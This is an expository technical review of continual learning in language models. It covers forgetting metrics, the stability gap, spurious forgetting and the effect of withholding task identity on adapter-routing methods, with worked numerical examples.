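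In topic classification, the list of permitted answers can reveal which label is expected. Zheng and colleagues point out that "Sci/Tech" and "Computers & Internet" belong to different tasks in a sequence built from AG News, DBpedia and Yahoo. For an article about a new laptop, either label could answer "What is the topic?", and only the source dataset determines which is correct. A list containing only one of the two removes the ambiguity. In a class-incremental test, their method, which mostly freezes the model, beat its rivals on four of five sentence-classification benchmarks. The exception was this topic-classification sequence, where it scored 70.6%, against 74.5% for a replay method. They plausibly attribute the weaker result partly to overlapping classes, but they did not test this by removing the overlap.

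When nothing restricts the answers, a model can also produce labels that belong to no task. *GRID* (2025), which tests soft prompts without task identifiers, reports that free generation often produces related but incorrect labels, malformed labels or labels absent from the training data. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt would probably prevent some of these errors, so a benchmark that lists them is easier than one that fully withholds the task.

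Instruction-tuning sequences usually reveal the task in the prompt too, because every training example begins with a written instruction. *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2025) describes training models on a series of GLUE tasks after rewriting each dataset with a task-specific prompt. The prompt therefore identifies the task, even though the evaluator supplies no separate label.

A model may still fail to use the task information in its prompt. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports results on TRACE, a sequence of eight instruction-tuning tasks. The score on a financial task dropped to zero after the model trained on science questions, then recovered to 62% after the next task. Because the score recovered without further financial training, a loss of financial knowledge cannot explain the drop. The model may well have been answering in the style of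 the science task. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *SEFE*, call this superficial forgetting and distinguish it from essential forgetting, in which the format is right but the content is wrong. They studied models that process images and text, and argue that researchers must correct the format before judging how much knowledge the model has lost.

Evaluators can also reveal the task through information outside the prompt's wording. *CRAFT* (2026) describes "task-agnostic" inference that identifies a task by averaging a classifier's predictions over several prompts from that task, which requires someone to know that the prompts belong together. *iGSP* matches test images to a stored task using both the images and the candidate labels, so the labels help identify the task. Neither clue is normally available when a customer messages an assistant, because the message arrives alone and without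 a list of acceptable replies.

### What happens when researchers alter the instructions?

Changing the prompt would show how much a model relies on it, but the evidence here is older and comes from models that were not trained in successive stages. *Did You Read the Instructions?* (2023) removed different kinds of sentence from written task definitions and measured the effect on performance. Label information was especially important, while input descriptions contributed little. This suggests that the list of options in a benchmark prompt may matter more than the sentence that names the task. The options might help by identifying the task or by supplying the exact words the model should answer with, and this result doesn't separate the two.

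*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) makes a cleaner comparison using three versions of each task definition: the original text, a version reduced to the permitted labels, and an empty one. For tasks that require free text, the reduced version is also empty. Each model is trained and tested on the same version, so the experiment measures what an instruction contributes overall. It does not measure how a model trained with one wording responds to a user's different wording, which matters more for a deployed assistant.

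Experimenters could adapt this test to continual training by taking one model after its last stage and testing it on every earlier task with the full prompt, a paraphrase, a prompt without the options, and the bare text. They would repeat the test on a jointly trained model, because removing the options makes some items ambiguous for both models. If the sequentially trained model's performance drops much more, this suggests that the later stages made it more dependent on explicit cues.

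### When the restriction is real

Withholding the task identity removes information the model needs when the same prompt calls for different answers in different tasks and neither the text nor the options show which one is wanted. It also restricts a system that stores separate components for each task, because the system must choose among them without being told the task. It makes little difference when a single shared model receives prompts that already determine the answer, which seems to be the case in O-LoRA's tests on the 15 datasets. A paper can show which case applies by printing one complete test prompt for each task, including any options, and stating whether the system loads anything according to the task.

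Both restrictions can apply to the same assistant, and they need different remedies. If the company's assistant has one adapter for support and another for medicine, it still has to pick the right one for a clearly worded refund question, and a better router can help. If the support team wants threads summarised in one line, the medical team wants a list, and both write only "Summarise this thread", no router or protection against forgetting can supply the missing information about which format is wanted. If both teams send equal numbers of requests and the threads contain no clues, even a model that remembers both tasks perfectly will choose the right format only half the time, unless it asks.

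## How are evaluation curves read in each setting?

Testing a model on every task after every training stage produces a score matrix, with a row for each stage and a column for each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced this matrix in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, when, by their account, most papers reported only the average performance across tasks. Entry a(k,j) is the score on the test set of task j after training stage k. Plotting one column gives that task's evaluation curve.

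Suppose the company trains on support questions, then summarising, then medical questions, and records these scores between 0 and 1:

| | Support (task 1) | Summarising (task 2) | Medical (task 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| After stage 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| After stage 2 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| After stage 3 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

### Five scores from one matrix

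Average accuracy (AA) is the mean score over the tasks trained so far:

AA_k = (1/k) Σ_{j=1..k} a(k,j)

After stage 3 it is (0.84 + 0.70 + 0.86) / 3 = 0.80. Average incremental accuracy (AIA) also takes the earlier stages into account, by averaging the AA values:

AIA_k = (1/k) Σ_{i=1..k} AA_i

The three AA values are 0.90, 0.905 and 0.80, so AIA is 0.868.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined backward transfer (BWT) as the average change in each earlier task's score since the end of its own stage:

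BWT_k = 1/(k−1) Σ_{j=1..k−1} [a(k,j) − a(j,j)]

Support went from 0.90 to 0.84 and summarising from 0.88 to 0.70, so BWT is (−0.06 − 0.18) / 2 = −0.12.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed a forgetting measure (FM) that starts from each task's best past score instead:

FM_k = 1/(k−1) Σ_{j=1..k−1} [max_{i<k} a(i,j) − a(k,j)]

The best past scores are 0.93 for support and 0.88 for summarising, so FM is (0.09 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.135.

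Forward transfer (FWT) compares the score on each task just before its own stage with the starting model's score b_j:

FWT_k = 1/(k−1) Σ_{j=2..k} [a(j−1,j) − b_j]

This gives (0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.06. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used a randomly initialised network for b_j. For a language model, the pretrained starting model is a better baseline, because otherwise everything the model learned in pretraining would count as transfer from the earlier stages.

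FM exceeds the size of BWT here because support improved from 0.90 to 0.93 during stage 2 and then lost that gain. FM measures the fall from the 0.93 peak, while BWT measures it from 0.90. Averaged over the two tasks, the extra 0.03 produces the difference of 0.015. FM can never be smaller than −BWT, because FM uses the highest past score, and the past scores include the one just after the task's own stage. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, a task that scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after four successive stages has lost 0.3 by FM and 0.2 by BWT.

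FM uses a maximum, so noisy scores can inflate it. If a task's true accuracy stays at 0.90 but successive tests give 0.90, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.90, its BWT term is 0 but its FM term is 0.01. A small positive FM is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, especially after many stages.

Papers also use the same names for different formulas. In the survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, "forward transfer" compares the model's score on a task just after that task's stage with the score of a separate model trained only on that task. It measures how much earlier training helped the model learn the task, so it can't be compared with the 0.06 above. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) cites Chaudhry and colleagues for "average forgetting", but its formula uses the score just after the task's own stage, so it equals −BWT.

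### When a flat line is evidence

If the company gives each task its own adapter, freezes the adapter when the stage ends, and loads it according to a supplied label, support will score 0.90 after every later stage because the system runs the same weights on the same questions. The line is flat by construction, and both BWT and FM are zero. This doesn't show that shared parameters retained anything, because later training never changed the parameters used for support questions.

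Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments show that such stability can mean little. They trained networks on 20 tasks, using each image only once. Each task had 1,000 images of digits, all rotated by a fixed angle specific to that task.

| Method | AA | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| One network, trained in sequence | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| A separate small network for each task | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| One network, trained with GEM | 0.86 | +0.05 |
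| One network, trained on shuffled data from all tasks | 0.83 | – |

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* introduces GEM, which stores some old examples and corrects any weight update that would increase the loss on them. The separate networks forgot nothing, but each had only a twentieth as many hidden units as the single network. GEM scored 30 points higher than the separate networks, and in this experiment it didn't use the task label to make predictions.

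In the task-incremental setting, a flat line can be informative if the tasks have separate output heads but share the layers below them. Later training can damage the shared layers, and a flat line is evidence that it didn't. The reader therefore needs to know which parameters changed after the task's own training stage, as well as whether the tester supplied the task label.

In the domain-incremental setting, a single shared model answers old and new questions alike, so a flat line is evidence of retention. But the model also has to have learned the new task, because a learning rate close to zero would produce flat lines too. Chaudhry and colleagues measure this second failure, which they call intransigence:

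I_k = a*_k − a(k,k)

Here a*_k is the score on task k of a reference model trained jointly on the data from all stages so far. If the reference model scores 0.90 on medical questions, the assistant's 0.86 gives an intransigence of 0.04. If intransigence were 0.40 instead, a flat support line would mainly reflect that the assistant had learned very little in stage 3.

Adapters no longer guarantee a flat evaluation curve once a router has to choose between them. After a medical adapter is added, the router may send some support questions to it by mistake, so the support score can fall even though the support adapter hasn't changed.

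### Drops that stay

In the task-incremental setting, a drop at a stage boundary points to damage in shared parameters. The task label still selects the right head or list of answers, so the system can't be confusing one task with another. In the domain-incremental setting, the same drop has more possible causes. The model may have lost the content or started answering in the style of the latest stage, or the shared output layer may have shifted towards the latest answers.

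Class-incremental curves can also fall because the network has to choose among more classes at each stage. When the tester withholds the task label, Chaudhry and colleagues calculate a(k,j) over all the classes seen so far. A network trained on pairs of digits chooses between two answers after stage 1 and among ten after stage 5, so classifying the first pair gets harder even if the network forgets nothing. Domain-incremental curves don't have this problem because the possible answers stay the same.

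*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, by Zheng, Cai, Qiu and Ma, shows a clear, lasting decline. They divided 10,000 factual statements at random into ten stages and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them in order. The model reproduced 99.8% of the first stage's facts right after training on them, 82.2% after stage 2, 61.6% after stage 3, and 21.2% after stage 10. The stages are random samples of the same dataset, so differences in the kind of task can't explain the decline. New facts seem to have displaced old ones. The test is effectively domain-incremental, since every stage asks the same kind of question without a task label.

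### Drops that recover: the stability gap

De Lange and colleagues tested image classifiers after every training step instead of only at the end of each stage. They found that accuracy on earlier tasks often fell sharply in the first steps of a new stage and then partly recovered. They called this the stability gap and suggested that researchers had overlooked it because they normally tested only between stages.

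To measure it, they recorded the lowest accuracy of each earlier task at any test since the end of its own stage, and averaged these minima:

min-ACC_k = 1/(k−1) Σ_{j=1..k−1} min_n A(n,j)

A(n,j) is the accuracy on task j after training step n, and n runs from the end of stage j to the current step. The table gives min-ACC, in percent, for networks trained with replay. Split MiniImagenet divides 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks, and Mini-DomainNet shows the same 126 classes in four styles, such as sketches and paintings.

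| Benchmark | Setting | Tested every step | Every 10 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | Class-incremental | 73.0 | 77.4 | 91.3 |
| Split MiniImagenet | Class-incremental | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Mini-DomainNet | Domain-incremental | 9.6 | 11.0 | 15.8 |

On split MNIST, testing every 100 steps almost entirely missed the collapse in accuracy. On split MiniImagenet, the final average accuracy was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy reached on each earlier task averaged nearly zero.

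A second experiment varied how much the domains differed. Its three successive tasks used the same ten digits at different angles, so the test was domain-incremental. When De Lange and colleagues increased the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees, AA fell by 6.6 points, while min-ACC fell by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. Scores taken at the end of each stage therefore greatly understated the effect of the larger rotation.

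The gap also appeared in task-incremental split MNIST, where each task had its own output head and the tester supplied the task label. Three methods that store no examples, including EWC, showed it. A task label therefore doesn't prevent a temporary drop if the tasks share the layers below the heads. De Lange and colleagues left systems that freeze all of a task's parameters out of the study because they can't have a stability gap.

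Their explanation starts from the two influences on each weight update:

update direction = α × g_new + (1 − α) × g_old

Here g_new is the gradient (the direction that changes the loss fastest) for the new task, g_old is the gradient for the loss term that protects the old tasks, and α sets the balance between them. When a new stage begins, the network has just finished learning the old data, so the replayed examples produce hardly any error and g_old is close to zero. The first updates therefore follow g_new almost entirely. They damage performance on the old tasks, which raises the error on the replayed examples until g_old is large enough to drive relearning. The same happens with EWC, because its penalty depends on the distance from the old weights, which is zero at the first step.

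On this account, replay works partly by repairing damage after it has happened. Storing more examples doesn't remove the gap, which remained even when the network could replay every past example. The account fits GEM less well, because GEM is meant to block harmful updates from the first step but had a larger gap than ordinary replay. De Lange and colleagues leave open why this happens.

These were small image classifiers, and the evidence for language models is more mixed. *Beyond Static Models*, the 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues, treats an initial dip followed by recovery as a known but "theoretically underexplained" feature of continued pretraining. It also reports that mixing 5–15% of earlier data into the new text consistently preserved general abilities across six studies. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports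 an "extreme case" of the gap in models that continue pretraining on a new language. Its definition includes losses from which a model sometimes never recovers, which makes the term much broader. A permanent loss is ordinary forgetting, and readers can tell the two apart by checking whether the curve came back up.

Scores can also dip for reasons other than a stability gap. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that test scores fluctuate within a single pretraining run and that combining neighbouring checkpoints reduces the fluctuation. Small test sets also add noise. On split MNIST, De Lange and colleagues found that the largest drop within any 100 consecutive tests averaged 20.8 points with the full test sets and 27.8 points with only 100 images per task. A dip is stronger evidence of a stability gap if it begins at a stage boundary, appears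 in repeated runs, and is larger than the fluctuations in the middle of a stage.

How much a brief drop matters depends on when people use the model. If the company releases only the checkpoint from the end of each stage, customers never use the assistant during the drop. The drop matters more when a model keeps learning while in use. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) addresses a case closer to this, monitoring stability at each checkpoint as small models accumulate personalisation updates through an adapter.

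### Spurious forgetting

A drop in performance that lasts to the end of training may not mean that the model has lost its knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues tested this with 200,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. Because real datasets overlap with a model's earlier training data, they trained a new language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of these people. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0), which taught it a format but no new facts. Next, they trained it on the same kinds of questions about 20,000 people who were new to it (Task 1).

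Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1. To test whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout training, trained each one briefly on half of the Task 0 questions, and tested it on the other half. The two halves didn't overlap, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Accuracy on the tested half stayed near 100% for checkpoints from those 150 steps and was still 96% for the checkpoint at the end of Task 1.

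The curve that falls to 10% measures how often the first token of the answer is right, while the recovered curve measures how often the whole answer matches. This difference doesn't weaken the finding, because the recovered curve uses the stricter measure.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They think the model keeps its knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. They found that the first 150 steps of training on Task 1 changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier training on Task 0, apparently undoing it. Later steps changed the weights in quite different directions, especially in the bottom layers, which process the input first, so they tried freezing those layers.

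| Method | Task 0 accuracy after Task 1 |
|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 11% |
| EWC, better of two settings | 13% |
| Freezing the bottom layers, best version | 44% |
| Replay with 20% of the old data | 77% |
| Replay with 50% of the old data | 81% |

All these methods scored over 99% on Task 1. Freezing is useful when the old data no longer exist, but it recovers less than half of what the model could still answer after brief retraining. Even with replay, the Task 0 loss rose and then fell. De Lange and colleagues had described the same sequence of damage and relearning in image classifiers, so the two phenomena are probably related.

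The name "spurious" could mislead a reader about the consequences, because a customer who asks about a refund gets a wrong answer whether the assistant has lost the policy or merely can't apply it. If the assistant still has the policy, the company can retrain it on a few old examples, which is far less work than teaching the material again. To find out which repair it needs, the company can run the same recovery test on a copy of the assistant, training it on some old support questions and testing it on others.

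The invented biographies make the facts unusually easy to track, so the 96% may not hold for medical knowledge or for skills such as summarising. The experiment with 10,000 real factual statements had no comparable recovery test, so some of that decline may also have been spurious. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that spurious forgetting arises because task alignment reaches only the first few tokens of an answer. This explanation would fit the speed of both the loss and the recovery, since a wrong opening can spoil an answer the model could otherwise have completed. The paper recommends training that maintains alignment over about 10 to 20 tokens.

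### Early and late rises

In the worked example, the medical score rises from 0.45 to 0.50 and then 0.55 before any medical training. In the domain-incremental setting, such a rise can show transfer between domains, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. For example, learning to answer refund questions about clothes may well help with refund questions about phones. But the model may only have learned to give short answers in the format the scorer expects. Including a few sample questions and answers in the starting model's prompt would raise its baseline and show how much of the gain came from format.

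Early scores mean much less when each task has its own components. Before stage 3 there is no medical adapter, so the tester has to use the unmodified main model, another task's adapter or an untrained one. If the tester uses the frozen main model, the score can't change, so FWT is always zero. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato note that one shouldn't expect much forward transfer when the task label is only a number. A written description of the task could help more, because it lets a model relate the new task to tasks it has already learned.

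A rise after training has moved on to another task can show backward transfer, as when support improves from 0.90 to 0.93 during stage 2. In the domain-incremental setting, this means that training on the new domain improved the shared model on the old one, as with GEM's BWT of +0.05 on the rotated digits. Late rises can also occur in the task-incremental setting if the tasks share some layers. For example, GEM had positive backward transfer on a sequence of photograph classes with a separate classifier for each task. With a frozen adapter and a supplied label, the curve stays flat.

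A late rise in a task's score may also be a recovery from earlier forgetting. Only a rise above the score just after training counts as backward transfer. In the TRACE run by Zheng, Cai and colleagues, the financial task scored 71.3 just after training, 0 after stage 5, and 62.4 and 66.6 after the next two stages. The task never regained its original score, so its contribution to BWT stayed negative, even though a plot starting at stage 5 would show a large gain.

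In preference training, the vertical axis may show a mean preference score instead of accuracy. A rise then means the reward model predicts more favourable human judgements.

### What the averages leave out

The final average in the same TRACE run does not show a temporary collapse at stage 5, when two tasks, the financial one and a Chinese stance-detection task, scored zero. AA fell from 50.9 after stage 4 to 35.6 after stage 5, then rose to 51.2 after stage 6. Testing the model only after stage 8 would have given an AA of 47.4 and missed the collapse. The final BWT was −15.7 and the final FM was 15.7. The zeros affect neither metric, because BWT compares each task's final score with its score just after training on that task, and FM compares the final score with the task's past peak.

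AIA reflects such a collapse, provided that the model was tested at the time. Zheng, Cai and colleagues also ran TRACE with the model's bottom layer frozen after the first stage. Neither task then fell to zero, but the final AA hardly changed, at 47.8. AIA, calculated from their stage-by-stage scores, was about 55 with the frozen layer and 49 without it. The comparison shows how AIA can change while final AA barely does, but it is weak evidence for freezing because the published stance-detection scores for one and two frozen layers are identical to two decimals from stage 2 onwards. Two separate training runs are unlikely to match so closely, so a copying error seems likely.

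TRACE also averages scores on different scales. Most of its tasks use accuracy, but the summarising task measures overlap with a reference summary, the programming task measures how closely the code matches the expected line, and the simplification task has its own scale. If training raised the company's summarising score from 0.35 to 0.45, a later fall of 0.10 would erase that gain. A fall in support accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80 would affect BWT and FM by the same amount but be far less serious. Reporting each loss as a share of the gain from training would make the two easier to compare.

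Chance levels differ as well. If task 2 in the worked example had two possible answers, guessing would score 0.50, and the fall from 0.88 to 0.70 would remove 47% of the model's advantage over guessing. With ten possible answers, guessing would score 0.10, and the same fall would remove only 23%. Comparisons between settings are therefore risky, because a task label can shorten the list of possible answers. Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort (2022) point out in *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* that when each task has only one class, the task label gives the model the answer.

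An average can also hide large differences between old and recent tasks. After the ten stages of factual statements, the model's AA was 62.5%, but it scored 21.2% on the oldest stage, 57.5% on the fifth and 99.7% on the newest.

The order of the stages affects some scores even when the model forgets nothing. Suppose three tasks always score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 once the model has trained on them. Trained in that order, the model has AA values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and an AIA of 0.8. In the reverse order, the AA values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the AIA is 0.6. The final model is equally good in both cases, and BWT is zero. When a model does forget, BWT also depends on the order, because it leaves out the last task and the score on the first task has the most time to fall. Two methods are therefore comparable on AIA or BWT only if they trained on the same tasks in the same order, and preferably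 the comparison is repeated for several orders.

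## How much is lost when the task identity is withheld?

The most direct way to measure the effect of withholding the task identity is to test the same trained system with and without it. Wang, Adel and colleagues did this for their method MoCL on four benchmarks, and its average score fell by 5 to 19 points without the identity. *Scalable Language Model with Generalized Continual Learning* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss of only about one point for a different system on one of the same benchmarks. The loss therefore depends heavily on how a system chooses its parameters when the task identity is not given.

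### The same modules tested both ways

MoCL freezes the main language model and trains a small module for each task, such as an adapter. It also learns a feature vector v_k for each task k, which represents that task's typical inputs. The system turns each input into a vector x of the same length and calculates a matching score from the angle between the two:

α_k = cos(x, v_k)

While it trains on task n, it uses a blend of all the modules so far, weighted by these scores:

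P′_n = Σ_{k=1..n} α_k P_k

Only the newest module and its feature vector change. An input that resembles those from an earlier task can therefore use that task's module without changing it.

MoCL loads the task's module when it is given the task identity. Otherwise, it blends all the modules according to their matching scores, so a bad match produces a bad mixture rather than a completely wrong module.

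| Benchmark | Model | Identity supplied | Identity withheld | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science: research papers from 7 fields | BERT | 90.6 | 79.2 | 11.4 |
| AfriSenti: sentiment in 12 African languages | AfroXLMR | 56.8 | 45.6 | 11.2 |
| Five text-classification datasets | BERT | 79.4 | 74.1 | 5.3 |
| Four of those datasets, with very few training examples | T5 | 75.9 | 56.8 | 19.1 |

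The AfriSenti scores are F1, which reflects both missed and false detections, and the other scores are accuracy. All of these models are small and old by current standards, so the exact losses are mainly of historical interest.

T5's drop in accuracy without the task identity varied widely by stage order and by task. With the identity, the average stayed between 75.4 and 76.7 across stage orders. Without it, the average was 47.8 in one order and 71.5 in another. In the worst order, accuracy on the first task (encyclopedia topics) fell from 98.2% to 32.0%, and on the second (Amazon reviews) from 48.0% to 8.9%, while the last task lost less than a tenth of a point. The modules for the early tasks had not changed and still worked when the system loaded them correctly, but someone who saw only the scores without the identity would probably diagnose severe forgetting.

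In one training order of the AfriSenti languages, withholding the task identity cut the score for Igbo from 56.9 to 26.2 but raised the score for Amharic from 58.5 to 63.6, presumably because blending in modules for other languages helped.

The AfriSenti result may overstate the loss in a truly domain-incremental test, because MoCL treats each language as having its own label set. A head shared across languages might well have lost less than 11 points.

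### The arithmetic of routing

Many systems load one adapter instead of a blend. Their expected score is

score = p × r + (1 − p) × w

where p is the share of inputs that the router sends to the right adapter, r is the score with the right adapter, and w is the score with a wrong one. Suppose the company's assistant scores 0.90 with the right adapter and 0.50 with a wrong one. A router that is right 95% of the time gives 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.88. One that is right 70% of the time gives 0.78.

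Compared with a test that supplies the identity, the loss is

loss = (1 − p) × (r − w)

A bad router therefore does little harm if the adapters are nearly interchangeable. If the adapter for clothes scores 0.85 on refund questions about phones, the 70% router scores only 0.015 less than a perfect one. The company can also work out how accurate a router must be to beat a single shared model. If the shared model would score 0.80 on everything and the wrong adapter scores 0.50, the router has to be right more than (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 75% of the time.

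These calculations assume that the router is equally likely to misroute easy and hard inputs. In practice, it probably misroutes vague messages more often, and the right adapter would also score lower on those. If the right adapter would have scored only 0.60 on the 30% of inputs that were misrouted, and the wrong one scored 0.50, the loss is 0.03 instead of 0.12.

Routing mistakes can also be concentrated in one task. With five equally common tasks, a router that is always right on four and right 75% of the time on the fifth is 95% accurate overall. The average score falls by only 0.02, but the score on the fifth task falls from 0.90 to 0.80.

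Wang, Adel and colleagues report figures for this loss using EPI, an earlier method that trains a separate module for each task and then identifies the task of each test input. If the tester supplies the task identity, EPI is the same as fine-tuning a separate module for each task. The difference between the scores of EPI and separate fine-tuning is therefore the loss caused by misidentifying the task.

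| Benchmark | Right module loaded | Module chosen by EPI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science, BERT | 82.8 | 77.8 | 5.0 |
| AfriSenti, AfroXLMR | 52.4 | 43.1 | 9.3 |
| Five datasets, BERT | 79.0 | 77.3 | 1.7 |
| Four datasets, T5 | 75.1 | 56.4 | 18.7 |
| Four datasets, Llama 2 | 76.6 | 48.4 | 28.2 |

The 77.3 for BERT comes from EPI's own paper, so the loss of 1.7 is less certain than the others. On the four datasets, a wrong module will usually give a wrong answer because the tasks use different labels. If it always did, and task-identification errors were spread evenly across inputs, EPI would have identified the task correctly for about 75% of inputs with T5 (56.4 / 75.1) and 63% with Llama 2. If wrong modules sometimes answered correctly, EPI's task-identification accuracy must have been lower.

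Withholding the task identity can also change which method scores higher. On the five datasets with BERT, MoCL scored 0.4 points higher than separately trained modules when the tester supplied the identity. Without it, EPI beat MoCL by 3.2 points.

### Ways of choosing without a label

AdapterCL, which Madotto and colleagues developed in 2021 for dialogue systems, trains one adapter per task and chooses between them by perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of n tokens:

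perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

The system runs the input through the model once with each adapter and keeps the adapter that gives the lowest perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's token predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If a refund question has a perplexity of 4 with the support adapter and 10 with the medical one, the system uses the support adapter.

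Choosing the adapter with the lowest perplexity on an input needs no separate router, but it requires one pass through the model per task for every input, as Zheng and colleagues point out in *Learn or Recall?*. Dai, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Incremental Lifelong Learning in an Open World*, ran AdapterCL on a sequence of eight question-answering datasets. Testing took about 11 times as long as with a single fine-tuned model, and the system identified the right dataset for only 52% of questions. An adapter with low perplexity predicts the wording of a question well, but it may not be the best one to answer it.

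Scalable Language Model, the system that Peng and colleagues introduce, compares the input with stored examples of a sort. A frozen text encoder turns the input into a query vector. The system compares the query with a set of learned keys, each of which represents the typical inputs of a task and has its own weight increment (a small change to the main model's weights). It then retrieves the K closest keys and adds a weighted average of their increments to the model:

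θ′ = θ + (Σ D_i Δθ_i) / (Σ D_i)

Here θ is the original set of weights, Δθ_i is an increment, and D_i is the similarity between the query and key i. If a query had a similarity of 0.8 to a support key and 0.2 to a medical key, the model would receive 80% of the support increment and 20% of the medical one. The system also splits the query and keys into groups and searches each group separately, so that one bad match does less damage.

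On the five datasets with BERT, this system scored 79.1% without the identity and 80.0% with it. Fine-tuning a separate model for each task gave 79.8%. On what appears to be the same T5 benchmark where MoCL and EPI had large losses, the system scored between 72.9% and 73.3% without the identity in all three orders. The texts therefore contained enough information to find suitable parameters, and MoCL and EPI could have avoided those losses by using it.

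Peng and colleagues also tested a setup that closely resembles the company's assistant. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on financial sentiment, then exam questions, then medical advice. After ordinary sequential fine-tuning, they asked the model for the sentiment of a tweet about a business deal, and it replied like a medical chat service, thanking the user for using it. It scored 18.0% on the financial task, compared with 71.5% when they replayed 1% of the old data and 89.0% for Scalable Language Model. The prompt had explicitly asked for the sentiment, so the sequentially trained model had enough information to identify the task. The three tasks are very different, which probably makes retrieval much easier than it would be for, say, two kinds of customer complaint.

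Dai and colleagues' own system, Diana, limits the harm that a wrong choice can do. It places four kinds of soft prompt in front of each input:

- a general prompt, which every task shares;
- a format prompt, which tasks with the same type of answer share, such as all multiple-choice tasks;
- a task prompt, which belongs to one task;
- five "meta" prompts, which the system picks from a pool of 30 for each input.

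Diana can tell the format from the question itself. It chooses the task prompt and the meta prompts by finding the keys closest to the input. If it picks the wrong task prompt, the general and format prompts are still right, and the meta prompts may be too. Removing the task prompts lowered the average score on the eight question-answering datasets only from 55.9 to 53.9. In the routing formula, r − w is small, so a mediocre router lowers Diana's score only slightly.

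Diana's training also includes its own routing mistakes. A system trained only with the correct task prompt gets no practice with the wrong prompts that its router will sometimes select in use. Dai and colleagues therefore start each task by using the true identity 90% of the time and the system's guess otherwise, then steadily reduce the true identity's share to zero over 3,000 training steps. This scored 55.9, compared with 55.2 when training always used the true identity and 54.2 when it always used the guess. The guesses are nearly useless at the start of a task because the new task's key hasn't yet moved close to its inputs.

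### Keeping updates apart or merging them

Progressive Prompts needs the task identity to choose which frozen soft prompts to load. *GRID* reports that the method has clearly negative backward transfer when it runs without task identifiers. Later training never changes the old soft prompts, so the loss must come from how the system uses them. GRID's own method roughly halved this loss.

The same paper gives results for two newer models. On one of them, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), ordinary prompt tuning averaged 16.9 with a BWT of −42.7, while GRID averaged 50.6 with a BWT of −25.3. Training a separate adapter for each task averaged 51.5, so by that comparison GRID lost almost nothing. But its BWT suggests a larger loss. If BWT follows the usual definition here, GRID's tasks must have averaged at least 63 right after each was trained, well above the separate adapters. Either GRID lost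 a great deal or the separate adapters were a weak baseline, and probably both.

On Qwen3 (4 billion parameters), prompt tuning had an average of only 14.1. Its BWT was just −7.3, mainly because it had learned little that it could forget.

O-LoRA adds every adapter to the model's weights, so it doesn't need to select one at test time. On the four datasets with Llama 2, Wang, Adel and colleagues list a score of 76.1 for O-LoRA, which they took from the O-LoRA paper. EPI scored 48.4 without the task identity, and separately trained modules scored 76.6 with it. Merging the adapters therefore seems to have avoided nearly all of the routing loss. But O-LoRA's benchmark prompts state the kind of task and list the permitted answers, which may explain part of its advantage over EPI.

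Merging has a cost of its own, because every adapter affects every input. Wang, Adel and colleagues also argue that O-LoRA's penalty on overlap between adapters restricts useful transfer between tasks. Progressive Prompts has the opposite problem. It puts all the earlier soft prompts in front of the input whether or not they help, and on AfriSenti its forward transfer was −3.5 even with the identity, compared with +4.8 for MoCL. (Forward transfer here is relative to a model trained on each task alone.)

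A single shared model isn't always the better choice. Zheng and colleagues used 150 types of user request to compare AdapterCL with their own method, which freezes most of the model and uses one classifier for all tasks. With the large version of GPT-2, their method scored 87.9% and AdapterCL scored 70.4%. With the base version, their method scored 10.2% because the shared classifier barely learned the tasks, while AdapterCL scored 71.6%.

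### Inputs that belong to no trained task

A customer may ask the company's assistant to translate a letter, although none of its three training stages involved translation. A router that must choose between support, summarising and medicine then has no correct option.

Diana sets a distance limit δ_i around the key of each task i. If an input falls outside the limit for every task, the system treats it as unfamiliar and loads a spare task prompt for the relevant answer format. Dai and colleagues train these spare prompts by using them in place of the normal task prompt on 5% of the training examples, so each one learns what tasks of the same format have in common.

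Letting the router label inputs as unfamiliar makes it less accurate on familiar ones. When all the test questions came from the eight trained datasets, choosing the nearest key identified the right dataset about 75% of the time. When Dai and colleagues added three unseen datasets and used the boundaries, accuracy on the trained datasets was 69%, and the system recognised 62% of the unseen questions as unfamiliar. A single fixed limit for all tasks did worse on both, at 65% and 60%.

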